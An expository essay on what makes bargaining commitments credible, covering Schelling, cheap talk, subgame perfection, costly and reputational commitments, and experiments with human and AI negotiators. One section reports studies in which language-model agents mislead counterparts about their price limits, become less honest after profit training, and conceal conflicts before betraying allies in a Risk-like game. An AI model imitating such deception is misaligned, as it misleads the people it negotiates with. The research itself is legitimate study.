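# Announced positions and verifiable policies: what makes a bargaining commitment credible

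## Bargaining, commitment and the example used throughout

In bargaining, two or more parties decide how to share a gain that they can have only if they agree. If a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and less to its owner, a sale can leave both better off, and the price determines how much each gains. A commitment means giving up in advance the freedom to act otherwise later. A seller who has made herself unable to lower her price will often get that price, because the buyer can only pay it or go without. But this works only if he believes her, and a seller who could lower her price has just as much reason to say that she can't.

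Usually the buyer has little besides the seller's word to rely on. She can freely announce "I will accept nothing below 70" and often abandon that position without penalty. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when it binds nobody and changes no payoffs. A seller who bargains through software can sometimes give the buyer a better reason to believe her, since he may be able to read the program or run a copy of it before the bargaining starts. How far he should trust what he finds is a harder question than it looks, and stating it properly takes a little game theory.

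### Dividing 100

A buyer and a seller have 100 to divide (in thousands of dollars, say). The buyer makes a single offer of x to the seller, and a software agent acting for the seller accepts or rejects it. If the agent accepts, the seller gets x and the buyer keeps 100 − x. If the agent rejects, the talks end, and the seller gets 10 and the buyer gets 0.

The 10 and the 0 are the parties' outside options, meaning what each gets if they make no deal. Perhaps the seller has a second customer who would pay a little, while the buyer has nowhere else to go. The surplus is the value of a deal minus both outside options, here 100 − 10 − 0 = 90. Both parties prefer any split that gives the seller more than 10 and the buyer more than 0 to no deal, so there is a wide range of possible splits and no obvious one to choose. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, saw that knowing the limits of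 the range does not help, because at any point within it at least one party would have settled for less, and the other knows it. In the example, the rules settle the matter in the buyer's favour, since he makes the only offer.

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent will do in every situation it may face. The seller's agent faces only one kind of situation, an offer, so its policy is a yes or a no for each possible x. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy". Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes strategies as plans of action for everything a player might observe. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, write a strategy as a function from the other players' actions to one's own. Schelling (1980, first published 1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, thinks of a player's strategy as the "complete instructions that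 he might give an agent" who plays in the player's place.

Suppose first that the seller's agent is flexible and accepts any offer of 10 or more. A buyer who knows this offers 10 and keeps 90. (The seller gains nothing by accepting exactly 10, but the example assumes that her agent accepts anyway. If it did not, the buyer would add a penny and the outcome would be almost the same.) Now suppose the agent is firm and accepts only offers of 70 or more. A buyer who knows this offers 70 and keeps 30, since he would get nothing from a lower offer and less than 30 from a higher one.

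Firmness has moved 60 from the buyer to the seller. The total is still 100, and the agent never had to reject an offer. The same reasoning applies to numbers other than 70. A seller whose agent was visibly set to reject any offer below 95 would get 95, though a buyer with only 5 to lose may be more willing to gamble that the agent is less firm than it looks.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

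The Nash equilibrium, the usual tool for predicting play, helps explain why the seller can't simply decide to be firm. It is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Myerson's basic argument for using it is that if everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would prefer to do something else, which would make the prediction wrong.

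The flexible agent and the offer of 10 form a Nash equilibrium, but so do the firm agent and the offer of 70, even if nobody has committed to anything. The buyer can do no better than offer 70 to a seller with the firm policy, and the seller can do no better than accept that offer, as the firm policy does. The same is true of any threshold from 10 to 100 with a matching offer, so there are at least 91 equilibria in whole numbers alone, and the equilibrium concept by itself does not determine which one occurs.

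The problem with most of them appears when the buyer makes an unexpected offer, such as 50. Rejecting it leaves the seller with 10 and accepting it gives her 50, so if she is free to choose at that moment, she will accept, whatever she had planned. The firm policy therefore contains a threat that she would not want to carry out. The Nash test does not rule this out because nobody offers 50 in that equilibrium, and a bad plan for a situation that never arises does not reduce her payoff.

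In 1965, Reinhard Selten addressed this problem with a stricter requirement, the *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which each player's strategy must be the best available from every point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. After any offer above 10, the seller does better by accepting, so the firm policy fails this test and the flexible one passes. The predicted offer is 10. Myerson traces this line of work back to Schelling. Selten had noted in 1964 that the cooperative game theory of the time assumed away Schelling's questions about how people commit themselves to promises and threats.

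Subgame perfection rules out firmness only if the seller can still choose after she has seen the offer. If the agent can do nothing but reject an offer of 50, its rejection is not a choice, so subgame perfection does not rule it out. The seller has then changed the game, and in the new game 70 is the right prediction.

Some players in this subject do best by being unpredictable, so we also need the idea of a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. In an example from Myerson, two players want the same asset, worth 99, and each either claims it or defers. A lone claimant gets 99, a player who defers gets 0, and if both claim, each loses 1 in the fight. In one equilibrium the first player claims and the second defers, and in another they swap roles. In a third, each claims with probability 99/100. Claiming then gives an expected 99 × 1/100 − 1 × 99/100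 = 0, the same as deferring, so neither player can gain by changing the odds. In any equilibrium, a player randomises only among actions with equal expected payoffs, and the other side's behaviour makes those payoffs equal. A buyer who checks the seller's agent only some of the time is playing a mixed strategy, and so is a seller who sometimes swaps the agent.

### Why losing freedom can help

Schelling argued that the stronger bargainer is often the one with fewer options, contrary to what most people would expect, and that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, he says that he came up with the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding treatise of game theory, and then watched it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

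His best-known illustration is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller knows it, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, because he would still come out $1,000 ahead at a price of $19,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party: if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, he forfeits $5,000. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would do better to walk away. The seller can see this and, unless he is angry enough to keep the house out of spite, sells at $16,000.

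The buyer has handed over the last decision. Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that one party to an accident may lose the power to prevent it before the other does. If one driver is going too fast to stop and a second driver realises it, the second has to yield.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, draw from Schelling's work two conditions on which the tactic depends. The commitment must be irreversible, and the committed party must reliably communicate it to the rival. Schelling includes both in his 1956 essay when he describes an irrevocable commitment taken "in a way that is unambiguously visible to the seller".

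Making a commitment irreversible is harder than it sounds, as Schelling shows with a flaw in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he gains by accepting, and the buyer is then free to pay more. A contract of this kind mostly moves the negotiation to the third party, and it protects the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has his own reasons to refuse.

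A commitment can also fail because the other party does not learn of it in time. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so whoever says them first wins. If the parties bargain by letter, however, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and if the two offers are incompatible there is no sale. The same thing can happen with the 100. If the seller's agent is firm and the buyer does not know it, the buyer offers 10, the agent rejects the offer, and the surplus of 90 is lost. The seller still has her 10, which is all that flexibility would have brought her, so the whole loss here falls on the buyer, who gets 0 instead of 90. If the buyer had been about to offer 40, the seller would have lost too.

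Unlike the house buyer, the seller moves second, so she has to fix a reaction in advance rather than a single action. Her answer to an offer of 69 has to differ from her answer to 70. Schelling reserves the word "threat" for this, a commitment to a strategy for second move. He uses "commitment" in the ordinary sense for tying oneself to one course of action, which in effect secures the first move. The seller's reaction has to be in place, and the buyer has to know of it, before he makes his offer, because after that it can only do harm.

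When both conditions hold, people mostly give way. Huck and Müller had economics students play a market game in which a leader chose an aggressive or a moderate quantity, and a follower saw that choice on paper before responding. The aggressive quantity paid the leader more if the follower gave way. In the first round, 15 of 20 leaders chose it, and all 15 of their followers gave way. In the second round, 17 leaders chose it, and two followers retaliated, reducing their own payoffs. This was a small experiment with students, so it is weak evidence about high-stakes bargaining, but it shows that a fully visible commitment can still meet with spite, as Schelling allowed.

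### Announced, checked and deployed

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. The ways they do have are mostly ambiguous or only occasionally available. One is to bargain through an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change and visible to the other side. For example, a board of directors authorises its buyer to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, the seller can see that the buyer is unable to offer more.

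A software agent is close to a literal version of that employee. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out that an AI agent's behaviour depends on its source code, so in certain cases one can predict it reliably by reading the code or running a copy in a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) mentions other things one can do to an AI but not to a human, such as running many copies at once or erasing its memory. In the example, a buyer with a copy of the seller's agent could test every whole-number offer from 0 to 100, wiping the agent's memory each time, and record the lowest one it accepts. A human negotiator would notice the pattern by the second or third question and answer accordingly.

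The older theorems remain true, but *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) argues that game theorists have mostly had humans or organizations run by humans in mind, and that such examples affect what a theory concentrates on. The paper studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn its move beforehand. This setting is related to program equilibrium, in which the players submit programs that can read one another, but here only one player can simulate the other.

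Two problems could limit how much a buyer learns. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, warns that AI systems built by large-scale training may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and perhaps more so, because humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to dealing with each other. She adds that even if an agent's decisions can be interpreted, it may not be possible to verify them in a specific bargain. Opacity seems to be a bigger problem for reading an agent than for running it, since a buyer can watch what a copy accepts without understanding it, but the difficulty of verification applies to both.

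A buyer needs to distinguish three policies, even if he can read and run everything the seller gives him. The *announced* policy is what the seller tells him her agent will do. The *checked* policy is the one he finds by reading the agent or running a copy of it. The *deployed* policy is the one the agent follows when his offer arrives. If the seller is honest and has bound herself, all three policies reject every offer below 70. A bluffing seller announces a minimum of 70 but deploys a flexible agent, and a buyer who examines that agent will discover the bluff. But she may also let him examine a firm agent and then deploy a flexible one.

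An announcement alone meets neither of Schelling's conditions, because it leaves the seller free to do as she likes and gives the buyer no evidence. Schelling remarks that a man can show that he has a loaded gun but cannot prove it by saying so. A check supplies evidence, but only about the agent that the buyer examined, at the time he examined it. Whether the commitment is irreversible depends on what the seller can do between the check and the offer. The match probability, written m, is the probability that the deployed agent follows the checked policy. A buyer who has read every line of the program may still have to guess m. He won't learn from the sale whether the deployed agent follows that policy, because if he trusts the check he offers 70, which both the firm agent and the flexible agent accept.

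## Why a costless announcement is discounted

Suppose the seller opens the talks by saying "70 or nothing", and the buyer cannot inspect her agent. Her announcement does not change any payoffs, so a buyer who knows that she is free to choose still offers 10.

The buyer may not be sure that the seller is free to accept less than she announces. Suppose he thinks that one seller in ten has bound her agent to reject anything below 70, and that the other nine have flexible agents. Offering 70 leaves him 30 for certain, while offering 10 leaves him 90 nine times out of ten, or 81 on average, so he offers 10. Then the seller announces "70 or nothing". A bound seller would say this because she gets 70 if he believes her and only her outside option of 10 if he doesn't. A flexible seller would say it too, because being believed raises her share from 10 to 70. Since both kinds make the same announcement,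 he learns nothing about which one he is facing, and his estimate stays at one in ten and his offer at 10.

Game theorists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium. The buyer ignores whatever the seller says, so she has no reason to choose her words carefully. If her words are then unrelated to what her agent will do, he is right to ignore them.

The existence of a babbling equilibrium can't fully explain why the announcement is discounted, because every game with cheap talk has one, including games where talk obviously works. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) gives the example of a firm with two jobs to fill and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. She and the firm both want her in the demanding job if she is able and in the easier one if she isn't, so she will tell the firm the truth. In the babbling equilibrium the firm gives her the easier job whatever she says, which Farrell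 and Rabin consider absurd. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Listeners need a reason to disbelieve what they are told, and the buyer has a good one.

### Two tests for a statement of intent

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. The statement is *self-committing* when the speaker has an incentive to do what she said once she thinks the listener believes it. It is *self-signalling* when she wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

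An announcement in a coordination game can be both self-committing and self-signalling. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one by the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. If they miss each other, each gets 0, except that anyone alone at the station gets −2. Susan says she is going to the second good restaurant. Her statement is self-committing because, if she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects to find him there and wants to go. It is self-signalling because, if she were going somewhere else, she would not want to send him to the wrong place. Roberto therefore has good reason to believe her, and they get 3 each. Without talking, they might both have gone to the station as the obvious meeting point and got 1 each.

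Suppose a seller announces "70 or nothing." Farrell and Rabin treat a statement as self-committing when the announced action and the listener's best response to it form a Nash equilibrium. Refusing any offer below 70 and offering 70 do form one, so the demand passes. But it passes only because a buyer who believes it offers 70, and the seller never has to turn down less. If the buyer offers 50 anyway, the seller would rather accept than lose the sale, so the announcement alone does not make the refusal credible.

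The demand fails the self-signalling test because being believed is worth 60 to the seller whether her agent is bound or flexible. The buyer therefore sees the same motive for the demand in both cases.

Some statements fail both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two partners, Susan and Roberto, each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both choose high and 6 if both choose low. If they differ, the one who chose low gets 8 and the other gets 5. Suppose Susan promises high effort. She does better with low effort whatever Roberto does, so she has no incentive to keep the promise, and she wants him to choose high effort whatever she intends. If both care only about these payoffs, talking does not change what they do.

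There is more dispute about messages that fail only the self-signalling test. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this failure can be enough to make talk worthless, even when both players would gain from coordinating. In the example that Farrell and Rabin use to present his argument, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. Both get 9 if they hunt stag together and 7 if they both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she wants to do it, since 9 is better than 8. But if she has privately decided to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would say "stag" either way, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing. This matters to Calliope because hunting stag is worth the risk only if she is more than 7/8 sure that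 Artemis will do the same.

Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. They may well be right about the hunters, since both do best if Artemis says "stag" and means it. The buyer and seller have no such shared interest, and the buyer gives up 60 if he believes the seller.

The buyer can also reply that he will pay no more than 10. Farrell and Rabin think that conflicting statements like these mostly cancel out. But they cite a 1994 result by Rabin showing that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what he would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because he can always give in. This guarantee helps a couple arguing about where to spend the evening, but in the running example the buyer's favourite equilibrium gives the seller only 10, which she could have had without talking to him.

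### Facts and intentions

Economists take cheap talk more seriously when it concerns something the speaker knows and the listener doesn't. Sally knows her ability and the firm doesn't, and she conveys it perfectly because she and the firm want the same thing. If she wanted the demanding job regardless of her ability, she would always claim high ability, and the firm would learn nothing.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed the case where the two sides' interests partly align in 1982. In Farrell and Rabin's retelling, Sally's ability can lie anywhere on a scale, and the firm pays more and demands more the abler it thinks she is. She would like the firm to overrate her slightly, but not so much that she gets a job she can't do. Exact claims are then useless, because if the firm subtracts a fixed amount from whatever she claims, she will add that amount to her claim first.

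Vague claims can be credible even when the speaker wants to exaggerate. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she wants the firm's estimate to be as close as possible to 0.1 above the truth. She says only "low", which both sides take to mean below 0.3, or "high". The firm's best estimates are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. If her ability is 0.25, she wants the firm to estimate 0.35. Saying "high" would overshoot that by 0.3, while saying "low" falls short by only 0.2, so she truthfully says "low". The more she wants to exaggerate, the less she can convey, and in this example she can convey nothing once the gap she wants between the estimate and the truth reaches 0.25.

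Cheap talk can matter in bargaining too, as Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than other items but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers choose a round number to show buyers that they will cut the price for a quick sale. A patient seller has no reason to copy them, because she would get lower offers and gain little from selling faster. The round number is therefore informative in a way that "70 or nothing" is not, since a seller would want to say "70 or nothing" whether or not she would accept less.

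When the seller says "70 or nothing", she is talking about whether she will refuse 50, which she decides later. Her outside option is already settled when she speaks, and in the running example the buyer knows it is 10, so she has no secret to reveal. (If he didn't know, she could claim to have a second customer at 65, but a seller whose second customer would pay only 10 would say the same.) Stating an intention, unlike stating a fact, can change what the speaker wants to do afterwards. For example, once Susan has sent Roberto to a restaurant, she has a reason to go there herself. For "70 or nothing" to work this way, saying it would have to make the seller prefer 10 to 50. Nothing in the payoffs has that effect, though something in people's psychology might.

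### Empty threats among people

Experimenters usually study this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If both care only about money, a responder's threat to reject a low offer should have no effect. *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2003) found that such threats affected both offers and responses, in the short and long run, and so did lies about private information. According to the summary in *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were more likely to reject the low offers they did get. The same summary covers a 2003 experiment by Rankin in which responders could only request an amount. Proposers offered more when the request was larger, and responders rejected more often when they had been able to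 make a request.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith have since reported fuller results in *Credible Threats* (2025), an unpublished draft. They had 294 people play 20 rounds each of a simplified ultimatum game with changing partners. In one version, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the responder $13, or grab. After a grab, the responder can accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her, in which case both get nothing. In half of the sessions, responders could send a free-form message. A first player who cared only about money, and assumed the same of the responder, would grab every time and ignore any message.

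First players shared 41 per cent of the time without messages and 58 per cent with them. Slightly more than half of the messages contained a threat to punish. Where the message came before the first move, 66 per cent of first players shared after a threat and 46 per cent after any other message. When the first player grabbed anyway, 43 per cent of responders who had threatened to punish did so, compared with 18 per cent of those who had written something else. The pattern was similar in a version where responders could write only after the first player had tried to grab once.

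One possible reading of these figures is that hot-tempered people write threats and would have punished anyway. A threat would then be informative for the same reason as a round-number price, because it reveals something about the person who makes it. Responders overall punished 30 per cent of the time both with and without messages, which fits this reading.

Dufwenberg and colleagues think the threat changes what the responder wants, through anger. In their model, a player is frustrated by the gap between the money she expected and the most she can still get, and the more frustrated she is, the more she dislikes the other player's gains. If a responder expected $13 and can get at most $3 after a grab, her frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to her, where θ measures how prone she is to anger, and punishing is worth 0. She punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about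 0.018. A responder who had expected the grab is not frustrated and takes the $3. So if the responder makes a threat and both players believe it will work, she comes to expect the $13, which gives her the motive to carry out the threat.

Responders' stated plans support this. Dufwenberg and colleagues asked them in every round how likely they were to punish a grab, and in the basic game the average answer was 38 per cent without messages and 45 per cent with them. This comparison is more informative than the one between actual punishments because it includes rounds in which the first player shared and the responder had no chance to punish. However, the difference is modest, and stated plans are weaker evidence than decisions to give up money. Probably, people prone to anger write more threats, and writing threats also makes them angrier.

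First players shared much less often when punishing them cost the responder more, with or without messages. When punishing cost $1, 85 per cent of first players shared in the basic game with messages, compared with 68 per cent without. When it cost $5, the figures were 25 and 8 per cent. Messages increased sharing at both costs, but even with messages, three in four first players grabbed when punishing cost $5. A seller who turns down $50,000 to hold out for $70,000 gives up $40,000, and an experiment with a few dollars at stake is not much of a guide to how often she would do that.

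Not every experiment finds that people follow through, even for small sums. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which participants kept most of their promises but did not carry out most of their threats. Only five threats reached the point where the speaker could carry them out, and only one speaker did, so the sample is too small to be conclusive.

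Boles, Croson and Murnighan found, in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, that proposers and responders were deceptive about equally often, though proposers told more outright lies. Both deceived most when they had the most to gain. Responders who discovered a proposer's lie rejected that proposer's later offers more often than similar offers from truthful proposers, but this did little to make the lying proposers more honest.

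A buyer who hears "70 or nothing" from a human seller should therefore give it some weight. How much depends on the seller's temper and on what she would lose by refusing a lower offer, and the buyer can't tell either from her words.

### Language models that announce their plans

The arguments from payoffs and anger don't show what a language model will do after it announces a plan, so researchers have to observe it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of agents each play ten rounds of one of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The agents ran on four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In half of the pairs, each agent sent a non-binding one-sentence message before both chose an action. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without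 messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them.

Much of that drop comes from two of the models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages they switched more than 90 per cent of the time, mostly by alternating mechanically between the two actions, and with messages they largely stopped. The other two models, Gemma and Falcon, switched less to begin with, and messages reduced their switching by only 15 and 8 percentage points.

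The figure also measures persistence, not whether agents keep their word. Lorè and colleagues compare each action with the agent's previous action and never with its message, so an agent that announced cooperation in all ten rounds and defected in all ten would count as perfectly stable. They do find that messages made the agents choose the mutually beneficial action more often, by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game. The increase also appeared in the prisoner's dilemma, where talk should make no difference to selfish players, so these models too respond to cheap talk more than the theory predicts. But a buyer facing a threat needs other evidence to judge whether the agent does what it says.

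*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how honestly language models bargain. Pairs of agents haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds, each naming a price and sending a message in every round. Each had a private limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would take, and in some trials one agent knew both limits while the other knew only its own. Another language model, which could see everything, scored the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full candour against its own interest, with 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they routinely misled the other side but seldom told an outright lie. In one trial, a seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

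The receiving agents were slightly too trusting, with average scores of 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity. Yet the better-informed agents did not benefit from this trust. They took only 28 to 42 per cent of the surplus, apparently because they conceded towards the ambitious opening prices of less-informed opponents. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents to earn more from their deals. The trained agents bargained better but were less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, they bargained aggressively, which favoured the seller and reduced their combined gain.

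These agents mostly misrepresented a fact, their own limit, and did not threaten to walk away. The finding still bears on threats, because training an agent for profit rewards any statement that brings in money, whether or not it is true. A buyer who knows that the seller's agent was trained this way should trust all its announcements less.

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, directly measured whether agents keep their word in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over a map, each with a secret objective, and can make private deals such as a promise not to attack. No rule enforces the deals, so the only deterrent to breaking one is how the other players might react. Forty people played 82 games, with one person against three AI opponents in each game. The researchers then ran games among AI agents from the same starting positions.

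Agents drawn from a mix of six models kept 70.2 per cent of their agreements and people kept 65.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept 77.7 per cent, significantly more than people did. Based on the reasoning that agents wrote privately before they spoke, O'Neill and colleagues found that Gemini was also more deceptive, with deceptive messages in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations compared with 20.2 per cent of the mixed group's. An agent can keep an agreement while hiding why it wanted one. In one game, an agent hid from its ally that their objectives conflicted, kept the alliance while the ally's troops were useful, and won by turning on the ally at the end.

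A rate of about 70 per cent probably overstates how reliable a threat like the seller's would be. Both sides had accepted the deals in the game, often because both gained from them at the time, and a player who broke one still had to face the other players for the rest of the game. In the running example, only the seller wants "70 or nothing", and the talks end with the agent's answer.

The agents' honesty also depends on what their owners tell them. O'Neill and colleagues found that telling agents in their prompts to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. An owner who wants to win therefore has a reason to add that instruction, and the other side sees only the resulting messages.

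## Announcements that are costly to abandon

The seller's "70 or nothing" was not credible because she could abandon it without penalty. Suppose instead that she announces a demand D and, like Schelling's house buyer, makes a bet, under which she must pay a third party a penalty K if she accepts less than D. The buyer knows both numbers. If he offers less than D, she gets his offer minus K by accepting and 10 by refusing, so she accepts any such offer of at least 10 + K. She also accepts any offer of D or more, because she then pays no penalty. The buyer therefore offers the smaller of D and 10 + K.

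Suppose D is 70 and K is 25. The buyer offers 35, although he has never seen how the seller's agent works. He only has to know the penalty and assume that the agent won't waste the seller's money.

The offer has gone up from 10 to 35, but the seller is no better off, because she accepted less than 70 and must pay the penalty of 25, which leaves her with 10. Her demand was too high for a penalty of that size. If she had announced 35, the buyer would still have offered 35, and she would have kept all of it. To get 70 this way, she needs a penalty of at least 60.

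The seller can also come out ahead if someone else bears the loss. Schelling's example, which *Commitment Tactics* (2009) discusses, is a union whose officials stir up the members before a wage negotiation. The union means to insist on $2 and expects management to counter with $1.60. Once the members are determined to have $2, an official who settles for less may lose his post, but the members still collect the wage. Similarly, if the seller's negotiator would personally suffer the loss of 25 and has the last word on the deal, an offer of 35 leaves the seller with the full 35.

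### Penalties that grow with the retreat

A fixed penalty is the same whether a bargainer retreats slightly or gives in completely. Often the penalty depends on how far the bargainer retreats, since a union official who demanded $2 can explain away $1.95 more easily than $1.60. Suppose a seller who would otherwise accept 10 demands 70 and loses 1 for every unit she falls short. She accepts an offer of 50, which leaves her with 30 after the penalty, but refuses an offer of 30, which would leave her with −10. The lowest offer she accepts is 40, which leaves her with 10. At that price, the buyer pays 30 more than he would have without the penalty, but the seller gains nothing because she loses the extra 30 to the penalty.

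How firmly a bargainer is committed therefore depends partly on what the other side asks of her. This idea is central to Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, in which the cost of conceding lets each side commit, and the two sides' demands determine how strongly. If a buyer asks for a small retreat, the seller may agree, but if he asks for a large one, she may prefer no deal.

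The proportional penalty fails in the running example because the buyer makes the only offer and can push the seller down to the lowest price she will accept. It works better when both sides can influence the terms. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) studies two players who announce demands at the same time and can later retreat at a cost. If the demands clash, the players settle on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction that they will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Muthoo shows that, under certain assumptions about the costs, the game has a single equilibrium and a player's share rises with her marginal cost of retreat, meaning the cost of giving up one more unit.

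With the numbers above and no retreat cost for the buyer, the seller demands 70 and the buyer demands 30 in equilibrium. Without any retreat costs, they would demand 55 and 45, which divides the surplus equally. At 70 and 30, the seller gains 60 over her outside option, and giving up a unit would cost her 2, one for the unit and one for the penalty. The buyer gains 30, and giving up a unit would cost him 1. Each would lose the same fraction of their gain, so neither has the stronger case for making the other give way. If the seller demanded a little more, she would get part of the extra but lose more than that in penalties. Because the demands add up to 100, neither side retreats and the seller never incurs the penalty.

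Dutta (2012) reaches a similar conclusion in a simpler game. When two players' demands clash, each must either stand firm or accept the other's terms and incur a penalty. The larger a player's penalty for accepting less than they demanded, the stronger their bargaining position.

### When both sides dig in

In these examples both sides know what a retreat would cost. In 1982 Vincent Crawford studied bargainers who each know only their own cost. Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford showed that such talks can break down, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown if high costs are unlikely.

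Breakdown is unavoidable when commitments are rare, because the buyer does not find it worth paying more to reach a deal with the few sellers who are bound. The buyer who thought that only one seller in ten was bound offered 10, so he got no deal whenever he met a bound seller. If he had thought that nine in ten were bound, he would have offered 70 and always reached agreement.

Commitment is riskier when both sides attempt it. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen examined this case in 2008. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarises their finding that both parties may be unable to avoid making aggressive, incompatible demands if they can commit only before talks begin and an attempt may fail.

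In a simple example, two parties with no outside options divide 100. Each may try to bind itself to a demand of 90, and each attempt works half the time. A bound party gets 90 from a free one, two free parties split evenly, and two bound parties get nothing. Trying raises a party's average payoff from 50 to 70 if the other side doesn't try, and from 30 to 37.5 if it does. Both parties therefore try to bind themselves, regardless of what they expect the other to do. They average 37.5 each instead of the 50 they would get if neither tried, and a quarter of their talks collapse.

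Making commitments more reliable can make talks more likely to collapse. Suppose each attempt to commit succeeds 95 per cent of the time and each party demands 99 per cent of the surplus. Each party still does slightly better by trying to commit, because the other's attempt might fail, but both attempts succeed and the talks collapse about 90 per cent of the time. A party that expects the other to be bound prefers to give way only when attempts are almost certain to succeed.

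Few positions last forever, though. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model commitments that wear off at random times. The bargainers begin with incompatible positions and wait to agree until one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* uses the German wage round of 2015 as an example. The union demanded 5.5 per cent, the employers offered 2.2, and they settled on 3.4. Neither side held its position, although the result was closer to the employers' figure. Tatur models weak commitments, which are quite uncertain to bind a bargainer later. As both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution, so weak commitments affect the terms but do not fully determine them.

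### A reputation for obstinacy

A bargainer who faces no penalty for backing down may still be believed if some people in her position really are stubborn. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assume that each side has a small chance of being an obstinate type, who always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. Everyone else is flexible but can imitate an obstinate type for as long as doing so benefits them.

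They build on a result from Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook for the case where only one side might be obstinate. If the parties can make offers in quick succession, that side gets almost all of the obstinate demand almost immediately, however small the chance that she is obstinate. In the running example, by contrast, the buyer makes only one offer and can reasonably gamble on 10.

The difference comes from repeated refusals. A buyer who keeps rejecting the seller's demand must think there is a fair chance that she will give in soon. Each time she doesn't, he becomes more convinced that she never will, and eventually he pays. A flexible seller who sees that moment coming won't settle for less just before it. The buyer therefore gains nothing from his last few rejections and would do better to pay a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to that earlier moment, and so on back to the start.

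When either side might be obstinate, bargaining becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will concede first. Suppose two parties without outside options each demand 70 of 100, and each week of delay makes a deal worth 10 per cent less to them. A flexible seller who concedes now gets 30. Waiting a week reduces this by 3, but if the buyer concedes in the meantime, she gets 70, which is 40 more. She is therefore just willing to wait if the probability that he concedes each week is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. The same holds for him, and in equilibrium both concede at about this rate.

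Obstinate types never concede, so the longer someone holds out, the more likely she is to be one. If each side starts with a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, it takes about 60 weeks before only obstinate types are left. Nearly all pairs reach agreement, since both sides are obstinate in only one case in 10,000. But each flexible party expects only 30, which it could have had by conceding at once, so delay destroys about 40 of the 100.

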